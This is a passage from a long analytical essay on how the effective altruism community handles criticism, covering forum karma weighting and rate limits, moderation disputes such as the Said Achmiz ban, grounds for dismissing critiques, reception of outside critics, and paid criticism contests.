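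The nearest EA equivalent is Grilo's poll, in which 83 percent reported at least some pressure from their employers. That is more than twice FIRE's 35 percent, but the two figures may not be comparable, since one of Grilo's respondents was a call-centre worker who felt unable to complain about loud colleagues.

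## How forum votes and moderation decide which criticism is seen

When someone overcomes these worries and posts a criticism on the EA Forum or LessWrong, other users' votes largely determine how many people read it.

### How the sites rank posts and comments

The EA Forum, which runs on software built by LessWrong, sorts its front page by a mix of age and karma. New posts start high up, and those with high scores stay there longer. A reader can click once for an ordinary vote or hold the button down for a strong one. The value of the vote depends on the reader's own karma. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page listed these weights in June 2025, and LessWrong's *Vote strength* page has the same scale:

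| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote | New users' upvotes that two such voters can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

Readers can also vote on whether they agree with a comment. These votes don't affect its karma or ranking, so a reader can upvote a comment to make it more visible and still record disagreement with it. This helps critics only if voters keep the two judgements separate, and one LessWrong user complained that comments with low agreement scores tend to lose karma too.

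Posts that would interest only people who follow the EA movement get a "community" tag, and by default the Forum shows them in a separate section below the main list. That section includes both complaints about EA's leaders and tributes to them.

### When two votes outweigh eighteen

Suppose Mara, the invented researcher, is new to the Forum when she posts her correction. The site gives every post a strong upvote from its author, which is worth 1 point for a newcomer. Eighteen other newcomers upvote the post, adding 1 point each, and two users with 10,000 karma each strongly downvote it, subtracting 9 points each. The score is 1 + 18 − (2 × 9) = 1, the same as when she posted it, although 18 of the 20 readers who voted upvoted it. If the two had used ordinary downvotes, worth 2 points each, the score would be 15.

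The order of the votes matters too. If the two veterans vote first, the score falls to −17, and most of the 18 newcomers may never see the post. In the discussion of Pinsent's *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* (2024), one commenter compared an early strong downvote to a parliamentary motion to end debate, which usually needs a two-thirds majority. Another suggested that the site ignore a post's score until enough people had engaged with it. The first commenter saw a drawback, because quick downvotes also bury posts that break the Forum's norms, so moderators don't have to step in and look like censors.

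Downvotes may hide a post less effectively than the example suggests. Someone who had studied LessWrong's traffic said in 2022 that many of the most active voters browse the complete list of posts, where a negative score attracts slightly more attention than a low positive one.

Giving people with more karma heavier votes makes sense only if they are much better judges. Suppose voters judge posts independently and a newcomer is right 60 percent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If nine newcomers agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1. A veteran whose single vote counts for nine would therefore need to be right about 97 percent of the time. If newcomers are right only 55 percent of the time, the veteran's required accuracy falls to 86 percent.

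Weighting votes by karma suits a site that is filling up with people who can't yet tell good posts from bad ones. One LessWrong user recalled that the site adopted the weights partly to stop rapid growth from overwhelming its culture. They also make it harder to rig a vote with fake accounts. But veterans' judgements are rarely independent, so two strong downvotes may reflect a single shared judgement. Karma also records how much a person has pleased the site's users. That may be decent evidence that she can spot bad arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence that she can fairly judge criticism of those users' beliefs.

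An April 2025 *Poll* asked Forum users whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. Toby Tremlett, the Forum's content manager, thought they should. He said weighted votes helped keep moderation sustainable, and that he usually agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts. When he thought users had strongly downvoted good content, he strongly upvoted it. He may have much the same taste as the high-karma users, though, so his agreement isn't an independent check on their votes. Another user, under the heading *Vote power should scale with karma*, wanted a smaller gap in vote power, having seen a couple of heavy downvotes sink reasonable comments in long threads about animal welfare.

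Forum users have rewarded at least some criticism of the voting system. In 2022 a user complained that weighted votes worsened groupthink, and the complaint received enough upvotes to increase the weight of that user's votes.

### What the karma data show

In 2021 a Forum user downloaded data on about 5,000 posts and measured how controversial each one was, using a formula from Reddit. The formula takes the smaller of the upvote and downvote counts, divides it by the larger, and raises the total number of votes to that power. A post with 30 upvotes and 30 downvotes scores 60, while one with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 60^0.2, or about 2.3. Average controversy was low, though it spiked in 2016 and 2018 before declining.

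Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or individuals, though the analyst had expected them to be about ordinary partisan politics. But several of the best-received posts also criticised ideas and institutions, so criticism may get a more variable reception than other writing, but not a worse one on average.

The decline in controversy is hard to interpret. The formula gives a post with 50 upvotes and no downvotes a score of 0, but a single downvote raises it to 1.08, so the average depends heavily on how many posts get any downvotes. The Forum also changed its voting system in late 2018. Controversy would fall if members disagreed less, but it would also fall if the people who disagreed had stopped posting or voting.

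The Forum's staff later found that all ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. They thought this was because most votes are upvotes and nearly everyone has an opinion about the community. A post about a flaw in a malaria trial might get upvotes from all 40 people able to judge it and still score lower than a mediocre post about conferences that 400 people read. Karma also hides disagreement. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

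A post's karma can differ a good deal from the community's considered opinion of it. Another user compared karma with the results of a review in which members looked back and rated the posts they had found most valuable. More than half of the review's top 150 posts were missing from the top 371 by karma.

A 2026 dataset comes closer to measuring dissent. It contains ratings of posts by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, on 41 scales, including how contrarian the posts are and how much trust they express in EA institutions. The dataset can't show whether contrarian posts get less karma, because it covers at most ten posts by each of the 30 users with the most karma. People whose criticism was ignored are unlikely to be among them. The model also received each post's score and author's name before rating it, which could have influenced the ratings.

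Defenders of the Forum often point to critical posts with very high karma. These posts show that some criticism does well, but not how the typical critical post is received. Suppose 100 critical posts appear in a year, and ten score 300 while 90 score 5. Criticism will look popular to anyone who reads only the top posts, although the other 90 got almost no attention. The ten successful posts may also be similar in kind, because a complaint that many members already share, about a subject they all understand, will collect more votes than a technical objection or an attack on an assumption that most of them accept. For example, some users say that scepticism about near-term AGI does badly. To find out whether voters penalise a conclusion, one would have to compare posts of similar quality that reach different conclusions, ideally in a controlled study.

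### Rate limits and bans

Votes can also restrict how often a person may write. According to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, these were the main limits in January 2025:

- Users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week.
- Users with negative karma could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks.
- Users whose last 20 posts and comments had a combined score of −5 or lower, with at least four different people voting them down, could write one comment a day.
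- Users with negative total karma and a score of −30 or lower over the past month, from at least five downvoters, could write one comment a week.

Most of the comment limits triggered by poor recent scores didn't apply when users commented on their own posts. The EA Forum adopted the same system in August 2025, partly because new users were posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated text.

The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry reader from silencing someone. A user had warned in *Rate limiting as a mod tool* that otherwise anyone could look for people with low recent scores and strong-downvote them off the site. But a LessWrong moderator conceded that the safeguard worked badly for people who comment a lot, because they collect a few downvoters even when most readers like what they write. Suppose Mara's last 20 comments have a combined score of 3 and four people have downvoted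 some of them. One strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma lowers that score to −6, which limits her to one comment a day.

One user criticised a long post, defended having used AI to write the criticism, and then had to wait seven days before commenting again. A member of the LessWrong team replied that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad". On the EA Forum, a user proposed applying limits only when about two-thirds of the votes a person received were negative, and having a moderator review the case first if the person had a decent record. Staff said they would consider this when reviewing the limits.

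The LessWrong moderator who designed the rate limits denied that people were usually downvoted merely for disagreeing with the site's consensus. He said that good contrarian posts usually did very well, and that for a long time the site's most upvoted post was Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. In his view, people who complained about downvotes tended to argue badly or repeat old points without answering the standard replies. But he also said that low-quality posts usually gained some karma if they supported the consensus and lost some if they opposed it. If he is right, voters hold weak critics to a higher standard than weak supporters, and the rate limits then restrict how often those critics can post more than they restrict equally weak supporters.

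The EA Forum's guide to its norms, written largely by Lizka Vaintrob when she worked there, says that moderators will almost certainly ban anyone who mass-votes on a user's posts because of who wrote them, or who votes on the same post from several accounts. It also tells members not to ask colleagues to downvote criticism of their work. These rules protect critics from organised retaliation, but they still allow ten employees of a charity to downvote a post criticising it if each of them happens to read it.

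### Why people don't post

In March 2024, Pinsent asked why some regular readers of the Forum were reluctant to write there. Most of those who replied gave reasons that had little to do with unorthodox opinions. One found posting stressful every time, kept checking the score, and felt downvotes far more than upvotes. They had several short drafts but thought each would take ten times as long to finish because readers would raise every minor exception. Another worried about repeating what someone had already written. A third said that senior people lacked the time to argue with long, eloquent and wrong comments, and feared that hostile journalists would use a careless sentence against them. In their view, this was why many good discussions happened in private chats and documents instead.

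Two commenters described something closer to suppression. One thought readers were especially critical of ideas outside the established causes. The other said readers often downvoted posts about such ideas early and without explanation, and that similar posts by well-known members got far more karma. Deference could explain the difference in karma, but well-known writers also have more followers to see their posts.

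Tremlett joined the Forum's staff expecting users to criticize ideas harshly, and was pleasantly surprised to find that they generally downvoted unsuitable posts quietly instead. One commenter doubted that this was an improvement, since new users often can't tell why they were downvoted. A newcomer may conclude that readers disliked an unusual opinion when they were actually put off by a muddled introduction.

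### Protecting anonymous critics

The Forum allows pseudonyms and forbids members from revealing who uses them. Moderators enforced this rule when a user assumed that a pseudonymous critic of the movement was Carla Zoe Cremer. They asked the user to stop guessing and to stay out of the existing threads involving the critic. Cremer said she hadn't written the comments and would have used her own name if she had. The user apologised.

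Even a wrong guess about an anonymous critic's identity can bring hostility on somebody who wasn't involved and make other anonymous critics expect that people will try to identify them. In this case the moderators protected the critic, and other users also objected to the guessing.

But anonymous critics still have to trust the people who run the site. Lizka Vaintrob's guide says moderators can see users' voting histories and the IP addresses behind posts and comments. It promises they will use this information only to investigate serious matters such as fake accounts, ban evasion or threats to safety, and will never share the addresses. But they may explain a ban publicly even if this threatens the user's anonymity. Anyone who anonymously criticises the Centre for Effective Altruism on the Forum is relying on the Centre's own staff to keep that promise.

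### LessWrong's ban of Said Achmiz

The longest argument about whether moderation reduces criticism concerns Said Achmiz, a prolific LessWrong commenter known for bluntly asking people to justify their claims. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned him for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to teach Achmiz to be a good commenter.

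A member of the LessWrong team had earlier called Achmiz's overall contribution probably quite positive, and had suggested offering him between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment less or change his style. The site had also temporarily banned both Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, a user he had quarrelled with. *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* described the two as perhaps the most complained-about users since the site's relaunch, but also as having many good qualities. The moderators banned both sides of the quarrel, which is some evidence that they were enforcing a standard of conduct.

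Achmiz rejected Habryka's account. He thought that saying he had failed to "understand" something assumed the moderators were right, when he disagreed with them about what the site's norms should be. The case is harder to classify than a ban for insults. If a site bans someone for asking too many unwelcome questions, people can reasonably disagree about whether it has enforced a rule of conduct or removed a kind of criticism.

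The moderators' side argued that a critic can drive out more discussion than he adds, because people who expect an exhausting argument under every post write fewer posts and fewer critical comments. One defender of the ban, who often wrote criticism himself, said he was much more willing to comment when he didn't have to deal with such arguments, and that other frequent critics had told him the same. He said Achmiz's objections weren't always wrong but rarely deepened his understanding. He thought a site would get more criticism by rewarding good critics than by never punishing anyone.

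Opponents replied that the site would just get less criticism. Someone who publishes a good new idea may become known for it, but someone who refutes a bad post gets little lasting credit, because readers downvote the post and forget it. Few people are willing to refute bad posts, so losing one of them matters. The ban's defender answered that LessWrong now displays popular comments on its front page, and pointed to a critical comment there that had more karma than the post it criticised. An opponent countered that many people read a post before any good objection appears. He had found Achmiz annoying at times, but had also seen him make obvious and important points that nobody else had made.

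The disagreement is partly about numbers that neither side knew. Suppose Achmiz caught 20 errors a year that everyone else missed. If his absence encourages five people to return and each catches three such errors a year, the site loses five corrections annually. If ten people return, it gains ten. The returning critics might also catch different errors from those he would have, particularly if he was unusual in asking basic questions that others were embarrassed to ask.

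Some users objected to the ban on principle. One, in a reply under *Banning Said Achmiz*, called it "a critical step backwards" because of what it revealed about how the moderators saw their powers. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), an essay, argued that the ban contradicted LessWrong's stated values. Its author valued Achmiz as a check on sloppy thinking and wrote, "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." Vaniver, a user whose arguments the essay criticised, replied that he had never tried to refute the site's founding values. He cited Yudkowsky's warning that following the proper procedure doesn't excuse getting the wrong answer. On that view, a rule that protects every critic is worth keeping only if the site's users make fewer mistakes as a result.

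## How objections are dismissed, and when dismissal is justified

Hundreds of people may read an objection and not answer it because they decide it doesn't deserve an answer. Critics and readers usually disagree about whether this is fair, so it helps to look at the reasons readers give.

### Shallow and deep critiques

In January 2023, ConcernedEAs, a group of about ten members, published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, mostly written before FTX collapsed. It praised EA for being open to shallow critiques but criticized it for resisting deep ones.

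The group's example of a shallow critique is "We should rate intervention X 12% higher than we currently do." They wrote that such critiques are often technical adjustments, full of EA jargon and not critical of capitalism. Deep critiques often suggest that some fundamental practice is wrong, which would mean people may have spent years on a mistake. They may also criticise prominent figures, sound as if an outsider wrote them, or reflect politics that differ from EA's broadly liberal and technocratic outlook. The group's main illustration was the contest entry that warned about Sam Bankman-Fried.

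This list mixes content, target, style and politics, but a critique is often deep in some of these respects and shallow in others. For example, a polite insider's critique might be shallow in style but deep in content because it doubts that anyone should compare charities by cost-effectiveness. ConcernedEAs can cite its style to call it shallow if readers like it, or its content to call it deep if they don't. The list also includes writing that suggests outgroup membership and is "thus much more likely to be read as hostile". If a hostile reception helps to define a deep critique, the claim that deep critiques meet hostility is partly true by definition.

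Members also disagree about which critiques are deep. In the comments on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, the extract that draws the distinction, one user described their own pseudonymous post about an intimate side of EA culture as a deep criticism. Another thought it was more of a "community health suggestion", and that by deep critiques ConcernedEAs meant proposals such as switching from AI alignment to ending wealth inequality. A commenter on *EAs should read more deep critiques of EA, especially external ones* doubted that the recommended reading was deep. This commenter thought the most harmful parts of EA were the decisions behind the FTX disaster and EA's role in creating the leading AI companies, and that racism and sexism hadn't caused them. People seem to call a critique deep when it concerns what they think is most wrong with the movement.

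Karma scores are a rough test of whether a critique's depth predicts its reception. *Doing EA Better* scored 261 points. Five weeks later ConcernedEAs reposted its sections on critiques and pseudonyms, and the extract scored 8. The argument was the same, so its depth can't explain the difference. Many readers had presumably seen the material before, and one commenter pointed out that the extract appeared at the same time as a very similar post. Deep critiques can evidently be popular, but a high score isn't evidence that any organisation changed its behaviour.

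ConcernedEAs called the distinction a useful tool for thinking and invited alternatives. They thought it probably applied to most communities that try to find things out, but that EA had a particularly large problem. They offered no comparison with other communities to support this last claim. The distinction is a reasonably good reminder that some criticisms are more painful to accept than others. To use it for prediction, someone would have to sort critiques into the two groups before learning how readers had received them.

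### Alexander's opposite claim

Six months before *Doing EA Better*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many effective altruists read, argued almost the reverse in *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. He thought people in power welcome broad criticism more easily than specific criticism.

Alexander's main example was his own profession, psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting offered seminars on racism in medical training, gender bias and structural inequity, and he expected any psychiatrist there to agree cheerfully that the field was systemically racist. But the same psychiatrist might take offence if asked why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine, which contains the same molecule and is much cheaper. Psychiatrists can agree that their field is racist without accepting personal blame or doing much beyond becoming more aware,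 whereas the question about esketamine implies that this doctor is failing patients and should learn to use a different drug.

Alexander saw the same pattern in EA. One post told effective altruists that they were too individualistic and should learn from collectivist traditions. Alexander found its conclusion predictable, thought it threatened nobody's standing, and couldn't see what anyone should do about it. Another post argued that Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme did much less good than its other programmes, and that the funder had been slow to end it. Readers thanked the author, then argued about whether the post was too hostile to identifiable people and whether its calculations were right. Alexander concluded from this reaction that the post had touched on a sensitive subject.

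This is weak evidence, since he chose both posts and admitted that he was probably being unfair to the first. People who dispute a post's calculations may be defensive, or they may just be checking them. On Longino's account of criticism, arguing over details is closer to uptake than applause is. A broad critique of development aid based on randomised trials got 389 upvotes, at a time when a careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50. Those upvotes show how much readers liked the critique, but not whether anyone tried to answer it.

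In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, Alexander wrote that he had expected somebody to claim that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off the broad kind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz then wrote something close to that. In a reply that Alexander quoted and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) also carried, Mowshowitz said that when he had posted a tweet instead of an article, one of the main responses was to ask him exactly what was wrong. Broad criticism may therefore prompt a demand for details rather than a welcome. The psychiatrists' cheerful agreement is also weak evidence, because if they accepted only a slogan, their behaviour tells us little about how they would treat a broad criticism that they took seriously.

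ConcernedEAs described something similar in EA. After Cremer and Kemp published their paper on existential risk, leaders publicly called such work valuable, but as far as the group could see, they never discussed its content in detail. Another Forum user found people willing to discuss a flaw in a discounting formula, but not practical criticism or criticism of individuals. This user's experience supports what ConcernedEAs said about formulas and what Alexander said about individuals.

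The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish how broad a criticism is from how much somebody would lose by accepting it.

| | Would cost nobody much | Would cost particular people money, status or power |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Intervention X deserves a rating 12% higher | The criminal justice programme did too little good and went on too long |
| Broad | Effective altruists are too individualistic | EA should split its big funders into smaller ones within three years |

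The proposal to split the funders comes from *Doing EA Better*. ConcernedEAs mostly compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, while Alexander compares the bottom left with the top right. Both could be correct about their own examples if readers resist criticism because of what they would lose by accepting it, rather than because of how broad or narrow it is. Neither collected data to test this.

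### Six grounds for dismissal

Someone who resists a criticism because accepting it would have unwelcome consequences for them will usually give another reason, and may believe that reason. ConcernedEAs listed phrases that they thought effective altruists used instead of answering criticism, including "poorly argued", "bad epistemics" (roughly, bad habits of reasoning) and "bad optics". They accepted that each phrase could be used properly in an argument.

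One ground for dismissing critics is that they aren't value-aligned. ConcernedEAs said they had several times seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work for this reason, though they named no case. If a grantmaker did reject a measurement this way, they failed to answer it, because a vaccine's effect doesn't depend on the ethics of the person measuring it. Values do matter when the dispute is about goals. The philosopher Alice Crary called EA "a straightforward case of moral corruption" and concluded that it would cease to exist if it accepted the criticisms she endorsed. One commenter saw little middle ground between her worldview and MacAskill's. This may explain why her essay persuaded few effective altruists, but it doesn't show that she was wrong, and the same commenter thought EA should explain clearly why she was wrong.

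An accusation of bad reasoning bears directly on an argument if the accuser identifies the faulty step. The reader who called Cremer and Kemp's paper poorly argued did this, pointing out that it made no case for differential technological development and ignored the difficulty of representing future generations in a democracy.

A second reader in the *Democratising Risk* thread thought the paper argued for degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of the economy. Somebody else pointed out that it never mentions economic growth. Another user then quoted passages implying that society could halt technological progress, and someone replied that governments can ban facial recognition without shrinking the economy. The participants didn't resolve their disagreement, but they found out what it was about, which they couldn't have done if the critics had just written "bad epistemics".

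Reviewers of the same paper also complained about its tone. According to *Doing EA Better*, the paper went through 27 revisions to make it conciliatory enough for effective altruists to take seriously, and some people still called it "combative", "uncharitable" and "harsh". Harsh criticism can be true, but harshness affects whether people keep talking. One commenter observed that if critics keep calling your ideas fascist or morally corrupt, you will probably stop responding to them. The same commenter still found a very valid point in an article by the sociologist Linsey McGoey whose subheading called EA "the Dumbest Idea of the Century". The point was that EA has a blind spot for the harm that international financial institutions may have done to poor countries. Another user replied that critics who sincerely hold harsh opinions shouldn't have to water them down.

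Some people accused Cremer and Kemp of bad faith, or of "courage-signalling". Bad faith matters when readers rely on a critic to quote accurately or describe private events, but a dishonest critic can still find an error in a spreadsheet. Motives are also hard to judge from outside, and Cremer and Kemp asked about ten likely sceptics to review their drafts, which doesn't look much like bad faith. The commenter who doubted Crary's good faith conceded that some effective altruists had accused critics of bad faith without giving clear reasons.

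Alexander's objection to broad criticism was partly that it was stale. He noticed that any article about EA's openness had to go on to claim that EA only accepts criticism that flatters it. He thought writers would say this whether or not it was true. Suppose the chance that someone publishes the complaint is 90 percent if it is true and 80 percent if it is false. A reader who was 50 percent confident in the complaint should become only 53 percent confident after seeing it published.

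That is a good reason to discount the existence of the complaint, but not the evidence in it. If the article includes a rejected grant application and the funder's emails, the reader should examine them even if the conclusion is familiar. "We have heard this before" is a sufficient reply only if somebody answered the criticism last time. A community that has acknowledged a criticism for ten years without refuting it or acting on it has little reason to object when critics repeat it.

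The last ground for dismissal is that an idea is dangerous. When users in the *Democratising Risk* thread objected to any suppression of ideas, one person asked whether their objection covered methods for making untraceable poisons or catastrophic biological weapons. Another pointed out that the paper contained nothing of the kind, and that such methods were instructions rather than arguments. The person who had raised the question agreed that the paper was not an information hazard (information that could help someone do harm), but maintained that funders should take some care over what they support.

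Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whether or not the author's wider argument is sound, so a warning about them is relevant even if it doesn't address that argument. The author can cut the instructions and publish the rest. Another reader went further and thought funders had a duty to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. But this duty applies only after someone has shown that an argument is wrong. Funders who act on it earlier are protecting whatever they already believe. Cremer complained that EA treated everything as an information hazard, but the grantmaker who promised not to hold her paper against her also rejected the idea that publishing it was dangerous.

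### Where a community may draw the line

Many critics receive none of these reasons. In one recent case, a newcomer to the EA Forum argued that unsafe AI already exists because its training data reflects a human history of domination. Readers downvoted the post within hours and left no comments. The newcomer admitted that the argument might be baseless, but thought it more likely that EA didn't welcome dissent.

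One reply gave probably the best defence of limits on engagement. Every intellectual community sorts claims, at least implicitly, into those it takes as starting points, those it thinks mistaken but worth considering, and those it thinks too misguided to take seriously. Biologists don't reopen the case for evolution whenever someone proposes a religious alternative, and historians ignore most conspiracy theories. EA would have a problem if it put too few claims in the middle group, but ignoring some claims isn't evidence of that problem. The reply added that people a community ignores will feel dogmatically dismissed whether or not the community was right to ignore them.

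A commenter on the ConcernedEAs extract complained that the group seemed to assume effective altruists rejected anti-capitalist and post-colonial critiques because they were closed-minded, when they might have rejected them because the critiques were bad. The commenter asked whether EA should be equally open to deep criticism from the "anti-woke" right. This is a fair test of anyone who asks for openness in general. ConcernedEAs partly pass, since *Doing EA Better* approvingly quotes Tyler Cowen, an economist who is not a leftist, on EA's failure to foresee the collapse of FTX. But it asks members to engage seriously with critiques of "capitalist modernity" and makes no similar request for conservative critiques.

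Where a community draws the line between objections it checks and objections it dismisses matters more than whether it draws one, and a rough calculation helps to place it. Suppose that checking an objection takes ten hours. If accepting a correct objection would save 200 hours of wasted work, it is worth checking only if it has at least a 5 percent chance of being right. If it would overturn an assumption behind 100,000 hours of work, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough. By this reckoning, fundamental objections are worth checking even when they are much less likely to be right than small ones.

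Critics can exaggerate the stakes, and a community can't spend ten hours on everyone who says its whole approach is mistaken. But it only has to check each kind of objection once. If one person works through an objection and publishes the result, everyone else can link to it, and later critics who raise the same objection still get a full answer. ConcernedEAs asked for roughly this when they proposed that members who reject critiques should give their reasons. Without a published answer, outsiders can't tell whether the community has refuted an objection or just grown tired of it.

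Both sides should also have to meet the same standard of proof. Cremer said EA had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it, while reviewers demanded far more of her case for democracy despite a large academic literature. She was judging her own work, but her complaint suggests that readers who find a critique too weak to discuss should check whether they would have accepted an equally weak argument for the orthodox view.

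Giving someone a platform is a separate decision from answering their argument. In 2020 EA Munich, a local group, cancelled a talk by the economist Robin Hanson, who is known for provocative ideas. According to *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism told the organisers that they saw no clearly right decision, and the organisers then voted. The post argues that groups should generally choose speakers for their best ideas, not their most controversial or misguided ones, but that a small group had good reason not to host someone most of its members didn't want. Hanson could still publish whatever he liked, so the cancellation limited discussion much less than a whole field refusing to read his papers would have.

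### The reception of outside critics

Effective altruists don't reject critics simply for being outsiders. A Forum user introduced the physicist Michael Nielsen's long critical notes as a "powerful critical essay". The commenter who disliked McGoey's subheading thought an interview with Luke Kemp looked really good, although Kemp argues in it that wealthy interests have captured EA. McGoey and Kemp both attack the movement from the left, so this reader seems to have cared more about tone than politics.

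Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, wrote in Wired in 2024 that EA's charity evaluators advertise the lives that aid saves and give too little attention to the people it harms. Defenders replied that evaluators do consider side effects, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits before anyone can draw a conclusion from them. This answers the argument, because if a programme saves 1,000 lives and causes ten deaths, the deaths alone don't show that donors should stop funding it. But the reply doesn't address Wenar's other complaint, that donors should be told about the deaths.

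Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk, has had a much more hostile reception. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, EA and longtermism. They argue that these movements have roots in eugenics and encourage a dangerous race to build powerful AI.

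Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* responds to the argument rather than to its authors' characters. The article answers the suggestion that these movements resemble a religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. It says Torres's main argument is about wild thought experiments and what they might lead people to do. On the Forum, one user thought some of the outrage over longtermist writings faded on a careful reading, but conceded that other passages would alarm an ordinary person. The user added that it isn't very reassuring to say you give a shocking view only a 60 percent chance of being true.

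Other responses have been about Torres personally. In November 2022 someone calling himself Mark Fuentes published an article accusing Torres of harassing people and misrepresenting longtermist authors. It later appeared on the EA Forum as *Émile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment*. The misrepresentation charge is relevant to Torres's arguments, and anyone can check it by comparing Torres's quotations with the originals. The harassment charge, even if true, is irrelevant to whether longtermism is dangerous, though it could affect how much readers trust Torres's account of private events.

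In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, Torres denied both charges and described a "coordinated campaign of harassment, defamation, and threats" against a leading critic of EA. Torres said another pseudonymous account had published a very similar article in October 2022, and recalled that it had also sent several threats of physical violence. Torres also named a suspected author of the Fuentes article, but the identification is unproven. It relies largely on Forum accounts created minutes apart and on identical screenshots, which suggest the accounts shared material but could have been copied. Even proof that one person ran every account wouldn't show that the EA community had organised a campaign. Fuentes condemned threats, denied ever contacting Torres, and said he didn't know who was behind the threatening accounts. Because he is anonymous, readers can't easily check his denials either.

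Torres initially contributed to *Democratising Risk*, and confirmed an account in which Cremer and Kemp removed Torres near the end, after someone told them Torres couldn't take part. Torres denied that the two had misled anyone about this. The account makes it more plausible that some of the hostility to the paper was hostility to Torres. It also means that someone had a critic excluded from a critical paper before publication, for reasons that remain unclear.

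Effective altruists disagree about whether to answer hostile articles. The subtitle of Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, for example, describes a movement that "makes rich people feel good about being rich". Replying may bring such an article more readers, but one Forum user called silence an obvious mistake because people who look EA up will find the accusations and no response. The user added that a bad criticism is usually easy to refute, and that one that is hard to refute probably deserves the attention. A commenter on the Torres article agreed that critics quoted in major newspapers should be answered, since most readers take the quotation as a sign that the critic is worth hearing.

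Hostility between EA and its outside critics can also silence people inside the movement. One user wrote a left-wing critique of EA but decided not to publish it, because they expected readers to lump it in with the work of ConcernedEAs and expected bad-faith critics to use it to attack the movement.

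## What happens when criticism is invited and paid for

A prize for criticism gives hesitant critics a reason to publish and commits someone to reading their work. In 2022 and 2023, EA organisations ran three such contests, and the FTX bankruptcy ended a fourth.

### The 2022 criticism contest

The broadest paid call for criticism was the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) wanted to judge each entry by asking "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something important?" They set aside $100,000 for prizes and said they might pay another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course. Anyone could enter, anonymously if they liked. The 13 judges, none of whom could veto a winner, included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and four people who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on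 its board.

The contest drew 341 entries. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them, and nobody won the extra $100,000. There were three top awards:

- Alex Bates, who called himself a relative outsider to EA, won $25,000 for two posts. He had rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised it for not analysing its own uncertainty.
- Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of the "biological anchors" report, a standard reference on when transformative AI might arrive. She challenged its central assumptions.
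- Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for an approach to population ethics that does without any account of what is objectively good.

Bates accepted GiveWell's aims but wanted better calculations, while Gloor rejected a premise that many effective altruists rely on. One winner of a $5,000 prize listed failings at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was helping to run the contest. Another, Nuño Sempere, wrote the critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme that Scott Alexander used as an example of specific criticism. Judges with a conflict of interest recused themselves in several of these cases, and the panel was evidently willing to reward criticism of its members' employers.

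The judges had fewer attacks from the political left to choose from, which one left-leaning judge thought was the weakest part of the contest. That judge also noticed that the movement's loudest online critics hadn't entered, but people who want EA to disappear have little reason to help improve it.

The judges cast nearly 800 votes, between two and three per entry, so luck must have affected the results. One entrant suspected that nobody had read their entry, because only one of the two typos they had pointed out on an EA website had disappeared. That is poor evidence, since the judges weren't responsible for correcting websites.

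### What a prize is worth to a critic

The prizes averaged about $350 per entry. Mara's expected loss from publishing was $5,000, against a gain she valued at $2,000, so another $350 wouldn't change her decision. Her expected prize would have to be more than $3,000, which is reasonable only if she thinks her entry is much better than most.

Anonymity would help a critic with something to lose more than prize money would, because it removes most of the expected loss from speaking out. Two of the seven runners-up entered as "eaanonymous1234" and "AnonymousEAForumAccount" and won $5,000 each. Prizes therefore probably attract people who have little to fear or can hide who they are, and do less to encourage a critic whose colleagues would recognise her argument.

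### The contests run by GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

GiveWell's "Change Our Mind" contest, open until the end of October 2022, had a narrower focus and asked for critiques of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses. *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) told entrants that excellent work might change how GiveWell allocated millions of dollars. GiveWell received 49 entries, chose two first-place winners, and called the contest its most successful attempt so far to get criticism from the public.

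The Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, had started a competition about AI before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its own AI Worldviews Contest as the successor. The new prizes were much smaller, but Open Philanthropy hoped they would persuade people who had begun work for the Future Fund's competition to publish it. It wanted new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was.

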